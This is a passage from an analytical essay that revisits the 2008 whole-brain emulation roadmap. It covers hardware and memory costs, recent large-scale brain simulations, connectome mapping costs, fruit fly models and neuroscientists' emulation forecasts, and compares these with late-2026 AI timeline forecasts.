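The 64-bit row is the fair test of the 2008 forecast because both use Linpack. Peak 32-bit speed gives nearly the same result. It is useful for comparing chips across many years, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses it as the standard format. At 16 bits, the rack delivers 37 gigaflops per dollar, which is sixteen times the commodity forecast but only a twentieth of the supercomputer forecast.

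It is uncertain whether an emulation could use the 16-bit speed. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) found that a model of a small piece of cortex still gave accurate results with its synaptic weights stored in 16 bits. However, AI chips reach their highest speeds when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and the active synapses in a brain model are few and scattered. If an emulation could use the full 16-bit rate, and if the growth of 49% a year continued, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS in about 2035 and the corrected 10¹⁹ in about 2041.

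The match with the commodity estimate holds for complete large machines, but it may not hold for every product a buyer could choose, such as consumer graphics cards. In 2008 some people already credited these cards with 5 gigaflops per dollar, more than a Vera Rubin rack delivers today in general 32-bit arithmetic. That figure leaves out the price of the rest of the computer, and an emulation would need thousands of cards with fast links between them.

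With a larger budget of about $835 million, a project could build about 107 Vera Rubin racks, which would hold 8,000 terabytes and reach 10¹⁸ FLOPS in general 32-bit arithmetic. The commodity estimate was therefore close in putting this level of processing within reach of a $1 billion project in about 2023. However, most of the memory in those racks is a slower kind attached to the general-purpose processors. Fitting the whole model into the fast memory beside the AI chips would take 386 racks and about $3 billion.

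### How memory fell behind

A Vera Rubin rack contains 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (stacked chips placed next to the processors) and 54 terabytes of ordinary low-power memory. Tom's Hardware put memory at nearly a quarter of the rack's cost. If that covers both kinds, memory costs about $26 per gigabyte. This is within the range that the market researcher TrendForce expected for the newest high-bandwidth memory in 2027, $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026).

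On the roadmap's trend, a gigabyte of memory should now cost less than half a cent, and it would have cost $26 in about 2008. Comparing today's $26 price with the trend is a little unfair because the trend is for ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the kind used beside AI chips. But even at a tenth of that price, memory would cost 600 times as much as it should on the trend.

Some of the gap is recent, because demand from AI data centres has caused a shortage of DRAM, the standard type of working memory. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) reported that contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, with a rise of about 20% expected in the fourth. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) gave TrendForce's own estimate for the fourth quarter as 10% to 15%. Either forecast implies that prices will roughly triple over the nine months.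 Without that rise, memory would still be about 2,000 times more expensive than the roadmap's trend implies, so most of the divergence comes from slower progress in the preceding years.

EconoTimes reported that TrendForce expects smaller increases in memory prices throughout 2027, but no general fall. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the following two to three quarters, although Yicai reported that shipments were still growing. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory and flash storage at 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

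In the roadmap, processing was the tighter constraint, but memory has become the larger expense for a low-precision emulation. At present prices, 8,000 terabytes of memory would cost about $210 million, while the racks needed for 10¹⁸ FLOPS at 16 bits would cost about $27 million.

### Why arithmetic speed is a poor guide

Linpack solves a dense system of equations and does a great deal of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. Simulating a spiking network takes much less arithmetic per number fetched. At each time step, the simulator updates the voltage of every neuron and records which ones fired. It sends their spikes to the processors that hold the target neurons, looks up each affected synapse and adds its weight to the target's input. Only the voltage update is mainly arithmetic, and for simple neurons it is very short. Processors spend most of the remaining time waiting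 for small pieces of data from scattered addresses.

By using chips that keep memory beside each processor core, Schöfmann and colleagues showed how much this waiting slows a simulation. Their test model represents a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. On four Graphcore chips it ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this model, and updating the neurons took less time than any other step. Using eight chips doubled the available arithmetic, but spikes had to travel between more chips, and the speed dropped to at most 15.6 times real time. On-chip memory is also small. At four chips per 300 million synapses, the roadmap's 10¹⁵ synapses would need about 13 million chips.

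Communication becomes harder as the network grows. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) described a human-scale simulation on LineShine in which the average message was 357 bytes long. Network links work efficiently with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so sending each message separately would have used about 4% of the available bandwidth. The team bundled messages going the same way. It also used the delay between a neuron's firing and the signal's arrival to send spikes early, while the processors computed something else. These changes made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version with standard communication routines.

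CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflops on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes (units with their own processors and memory), about 1% of those nodes' combined peak of 2.2 exaflops. A percentage this low is normal for such work. LineShine's 22 petaflops is the world's highest score on HPCG, a benchmark that Tom's Hardware described as rewarding workloads limited by memory and communication.

The roadmap assumes that every synapse is updated 1,000 times per second, but a synapse with fixed strength needs updating only when a spike arrives. Cortical neurons send up to about ten spikes per second, according to Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, so updating only on spikes reduces the work about a hundredfold. This roughly offsets the hundredfold loss from running at 1% of peak, which on its own would make the roadmap's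 dates about 13 years too early on the commodity trend. Synapses that learn need more frequent or more complicated updates, and how much of the reduction would remain in a real emulation depends on the learning rules.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware needed to run two kinds of brain model, both using 16-bit arithmetic. The simpler model has basic spiking neurons, while the more complex one has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. They found that a single modern GPU (graphics processor) could run a fruit fly's brain. A mouse brain would probably need a small cluster, and a human brain would need a large cluster within reach of the biggest AI companies. These estimates count the operations in the equations but leave out delays from memory and communication. Neither model includes long-term changes in synapses,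 so neither could form new memories.

### The largest simulations

Three recent projects show what researchers can run in practice. Feng and colleagues gave the details of all three.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion, spiking | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 9 million, biophysical | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes |
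| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion, spiking | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes |

The mouse cortex simulation ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, at an estimated 7.31 petaflops. Its neurons are closer to level 5, with more of the biology inside each cell. Fugaku simulated about 60 of these neurons per node, whereas CerebroSim simulated nearly 5 million neurons per node on LineShine. The nodes differ too much for an exact comparison, but the figures give a rough idea of how much more computing power the added detail requires.

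Both human-scale models have as many neurons as a human brain but comparatively few connections. The Digital Brain has about 560 synapses per neuron and CerebroSim about 1,160, whereas the roadmap assumes 10,000. According to Golosio and colleagues, the Digital Brain also does not store information about individual synapses.

Feng and colleagues compared the projects by size and hardware but did not report how fast any of them ran relative to real time. CerebroSim's main phase took about 2,900 seconds, but they did not state how many seconds of brain activity it simulated. Golosio and colleagues did publish a speed for a smaller model, which covered 32 areas of macaque visual cortex with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. It took about 15 seconds to simulate each second of activity on 32 older GPUs.

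They also projected that JUPITER, a European exascale machine, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. They ran their test network on up to 1,024 GPUs. For larger sizes, they built only the parts of the network that a few processors would hold, and measured the memory and construction time those parts took. The projection therefore addresses whether such a network would fit on the machine, but not how fast it would run.

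### Why CerebroSim is not an emulation

On paper, LineShine meets both of the roadmap's requirements for level 4. It exceeds 10¹⁸ FLOPS on Linpack, and its 22,680 nodes have a total of about 13,000 terabytes of memory. CerebroSim is still a simulation rather than an emulation, because it does not reproduce any particular person's brain.

Feng and colleagues started from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which cannot resolve single neurons. They divided the brain into about 20,000 small volumes and assigned each a number of neurons proportional to its grey matter. A second type of scan, which tracks the diffusion of water along nerve fibres, supplied the probability that a neuron in one volume connects to a neuron in another. The program then drew individual connections at random from those probabilities, and their strengths and delays from normal distributions. This procedure does not recover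 the scanned person's actual synapses or the memories they held.

CerebroSim's synapses also have fixed strengths. The team left out learning because it judged the biological evidence too limited to set the rules for a whole brain. Level 4 requires synapses whose strengths change, so CerebroSim falls short of that level even as a generic model. Its neurons produce plausible firing patterns, with steadier activity in the normal version than in one representing epilepsy. But the team acknowledged an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI signals.

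Random wiring allows a simulation to save memory in a way that an emulation could not. CerebroSim regenerates a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires instead of storing them. It computes a seed from the neuron's identity and a few other numbers, then feeds the seed to a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same targets, strengths and delays. In a test on 144 nodes covering 0.78% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. The index alone reduced it to 65%.

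Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap already listed a 2005 simulation by Izhikevich that generated its random connections on the fly. It had 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, ten times as many synapses as CerebroSim, and ran on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took about 4.2 million seconds, or seven weeks.

The computer would have to store the targets and strengths of a scanned brain's synapses, perhaps after some compression, because they come from one person's development and experience and couldn't be regenerated from a short seed. It would also have to save every change as the emulation learned. CerebroSim needed at least 4,608 nodes to run the whole-brain model, and these nodes have about 2,650 terabytes of memory, or up to 27 bytes per synapse. At that rate, the roadmap's 10¹⁵ synapses would need as much as 27,000 terabytes, twice what LineShine has and more than three times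 the 2008 estimate.

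## Present estimates for brain emulation beside AI timelines

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and funding for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. Views in the field have since changed. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. The fruit fly supports this view, because nobody has emulated one even though a single modern graphics processor can run a model of its brain.

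### The missing data

A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires. Researchers need recordings from living brains to set these parameters in a model and then to check its behaviour.

Nobody has yet recorded every spike from every neuron in a brain, even in a small animal. Zanichelli and colleagues counted a recording as whole-brain if it captured more than 90% of the neurons at once. Calcium imaging, which detects a slow chemical trace of a neuron's activity, covers nearly all of a larval zebrafish's brain and about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. However, it blurs individual spikes. Voltage imaging can resolve single spikes, but only in tens of thousands of neurons, and electrodes can record from several thousand neurons.

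Recording is also improving slowly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts the growth at about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, or tenfold every 14 years, compared with tenfold every 6.4 years for computing on the roadmap's commodity trend. Zanichelli and colleagues gave a higher figure of about a hundredfold since 2008, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling rate. That is tenfold every eight or nine years, still slower than computing.

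Researchers will probably be able to map large brains long before they can record most of their neurons. For a mammal, they would therefore have to infer most neurons' behaviour from their shape, connections and molecules, and nobody yet knows the rules for doing so. Learning those rules requires recording activity in an animal's brain and then mapping the same brain, and such paired datasets are extremely rare. Electron microscopes, which produced most existing connectomes, also reveal little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how a cell responds. Even good recordings may fit several models equally well. To tell these models apart, experimenters have to switch particular neurons on or off and observe how the others respond.

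### What a connectome costs

Mapping has made more progress. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, cost $16,500 per neuron, and that recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. Much of the drop is due to faster microscopes and AI software that traces nerve fibres.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that connectomes will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030, and uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human 86 billion, so these budgets allow about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.16 for the human. At the present cost of $100 per neuron, the mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and the human one $8.6 trillion.

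Since the worm connectome of 1986, the cost has fallen tenfold about every 18 years on average. At that pace, it would reach the projected $1 around 2060. Reaching $1 by 2030 would require a tenfold fall every two and a half years. One method that might make this possible is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. Researchers can combine it with molecular barcodes that label each neuron, so that software can match up the fragments of a broken fibre with less human checking.

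Cost per neuron is also a poor guide to imaging costs across species, because microscopes have to image the brain's whole volume. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so it has 20 times as much tissue per neuron.

### What fly models can and cannot do

The adult fruit fly is the most advanced test of how much a wiring map can explain. Researchers now have connectomes of the brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) for one female and one male. The female connectome is called BANC. The research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and partners mapped the male (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is*). Models built on these maps contain the connections of a particular animal, unlike the human-scale simulations, which are randomly wired.

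In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Its video showed a virtual fly walking to food, grooming and eating. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. The team joined an existing model of about 140,000 brain neurons to an existing simulated body. A few neurons that descend from the brain controlled direction and speed, with settings the team chose by hand, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. The visual system was running but had little effect on behaviour. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

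Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed why a lifelike video is weak evidence. They connected the 302-neuron connectome of a worm to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The body walked like a fly's, but only the artificial network had learned anything, and the team argued that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome.

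An obvious remedy is to leave the model untrained. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran 172,433 neurons from BANC with parameters taken unchanged from an earlier brain model. Their simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas. It reached 18% when they shuffled the neurons' partners but kept each neuron's number of connections, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off.

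A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt this experiment and traced the navigation to a hand-written steering rule. The network gave the rule a single number, the balance between neurons that favour approaching an odour and neurons that favour avoiding it. Shuffling the connections disturbs that number, so navigation fails even though the rule does the steering. The October result is still evidence that the connectome gets this balance roughly right, but that is a much smaller achievement than navigating to food.

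Muñoz Arias also tested both connectomes in simulated bodies and labelled every hand-built component. Sugar made both flies extend their mouthparts, and pushing a leg joint made the leg resist. In the male, a looming shadow activated the neurons that trigger escape. But neither fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay stable in the air without an engineered controller. When all six legs were on the ground, the fly tipped over.

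Some of the failures show what a connectome leaves out. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump drives the jump muscle's motor neuron partly through an electrical connection missing from the map, so Minnick and colleagues had to add it by hand. In their model, an odour also activated 68% of the cells in the fly's main memory centre, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly. They cut the output of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value to get a realistic response, and the model could learn to avoid a specific odour only after this change. Software that predicts each neuron's chemical messenger from its image had also labelled an important inhibitory neuron as excitatory.

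More computing power would not have fixed any of these errors. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* nevertheless describes emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons as possible within the decade if someone provides the funding, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### What neuroscientists expect

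The largest set of dated forecasts for emulation comes from *What are memories made of*, for which Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They invited researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and people listed in the programmes of a large computational neuroscience conference. Of the 312 who responded, 33 came from the first group and 279 from the second, and 230 completed the survey.

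One question described a brain preserved with chemical fixatives and cold, for which scientists had a detailed structural map but recordings only from other members of the species. The median respondent gave a 40% probability that an emulation built from this information could, in theory, reproduce the original's long-term memory behaviour. With recordings from the same animal before preservation, the median rose to 62%. These answers concern whether the information would be sufficient, so someone could give a high probability and still expect the technology to take centuries.

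Respondents then gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation of each species would exist. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median for humans, 2125, is about sixty years later than the 2064 in Sandberg's 2014 model. It is also less precise than it looks, because respondents had to choose from a list of years, and the closest options to 2125 were 2095 and 2150.

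Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group responded, so those who did may not be typical. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so emulation enthusiasts were less likely to select themselves. Two of the three authors work for or lead organisations involved in brain preservation, and a group that funds cryonics research paid for the survey. They would have an interest in optimistic results, yet the dates estimated for human emulation are late. A more serious weakness is that expertise in memory or modelling does not make someone good at predicting technology a century ahead.

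### AI forecasts in late 2026

AI forecasters predict much shorter timelines. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They defined this as roughly when an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

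The main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

Their dates have moved quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an easier milestone, reached when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029. Forecasts that shift by a year or more within months deserve wide error bars, and this group has long expected faster progress than most. However, in *Recent AI progress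 wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that both AI experts and forecasters with strong track records had underestimated progress.

The two technologies would probably arrive in the same order even if these dates are somewhat wrong. If the November forecast is thirty years too early, AI that outperforms human experts would still arrive well before 2075, the year by which the median neuroscientist gave human emulation a 10% chance.

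Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation, but they thought emulation was easier to forecast because there was no clear way to measure how far AI still had to go. This has partly reversed. AI forecasters can now track the length of the programming tasks AI can complete and how much it speeds up research, although they still disagree about what level of performance is enough. Emulation researchers have no agreed test of whether a model is faithful.

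Forecasters once used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when advanced AI would arrive. By 2018, supercomputers had passed the 10¹⁷ operations per second in Bostrom's 1998 forecast, but AI had not reached human level. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the brain's computing power to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. Her median estimate for when such a system would arrive was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

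AI forecasters now rely more on the performance of actual systems. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still estimated how much computing an automated coder would require, but they derived the figure from coding speed-ups, the length of tasks AI could complete and AI companies' revenue. Emulation forecasters cannot make the same change, because an emulation has to reproduce a particular brain.

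### Whether advanced AI would bring emulation forward

Most neuroscientists in the survey probably did not assume that AI would soon outperform them. If it does, their dates may be much too late.

One reason to expect AI to greatly accelerate brain emulation is that tracing neurons still takes so much human labour. Software already follows most nerve fibres through stacks of images, but people have to correct its mistakes. Experts correcting the tracing in a cubic millimetre of human cortex needed more than 3.5 hours per neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for about 150 million people. A human connectome therefore requires better automation, which AI progress should help provide. AI could also design experiments, write simulation software and search for rules that connect a neuron's structure to its behaviour.

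It would still need a brain to study, and a person or machine would have to cut, stain and image the tissue. LICONN, an existing expansion microscopy method, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours at a resolution fine enough to trace synaptic connections. At that rate, one microscope running continuously would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning it in a year would take roughly 900,000 microscopes.

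Another type of microscope, ExA-SPIM, collects image data 56 times as fast. If it could do so at LICONN's resolution, about 16,000 microscopes would be enough. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion, not counting chemicals, staff and data storage.

The factor of 56 is the weakest part of this estimate, because ExA-SPIM has reached that speed only at a resolution too coarse for mapping every connection. If the combined instrument were only ten times as fast as LICONN's, the project would need about 90,000 microscopes. The estimate also assumes that the microscopes never stop. If they ran 70% of the time, the project would need 23,000 of them instead of 16,000. Finally, the estimate allows for only one round of staining, which labels about four to six kinds of molecule. An emulation that needed 20 kinds might require four rounds and four times as much imaging.

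Preparing the brain would also take roughly 1,000 people a year, because technicians would cut it into about 1.2 million blocks and spend around an hour and a half on each. Robots could do much of this work. Nerve fibres must also be matched across each cut, and tissue lost there could break connections that no software could restore with confidence.

None of these problems makes a scan physically impossible. A ten-year project could manage with a tenth of the microscopes, and advanced AI might improve the instruments or help build them faster. But by these numbers, a human scan would remain a large industrial project even if the analysis were free.

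Learning how neurons change may take longer than scanning. Synapses strengthen and weaken over hours and days, but imaging them at the necessary resolution destroys the tissue. Each sample therefore shows only one moment, and researchers would have to compare many samples at different stages. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before experiments can begin, and each round may depend on the results of the last. AI could run more experiments in parallel or replace some with molecular simulations, but someone would still have to check those simulations against living cells.

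A cautious project would also emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it, and would have to watch the emulated mouse long enough to see whether it learned and remembered normally. The human scan would add another year, so emulation would probably take more than a year even after AI had removed every delay in analysis and design, though it would still arrive far sooner than 2125.

Emulation on such a schedule would also need funding. By then AI could do most intellectual work far more cheaply than an emulated person, whose memory hardware alone would cost about $210 million at present prices. The remaining reasons to build an emulation would be scientific research, medicine, or preserving a particular person.
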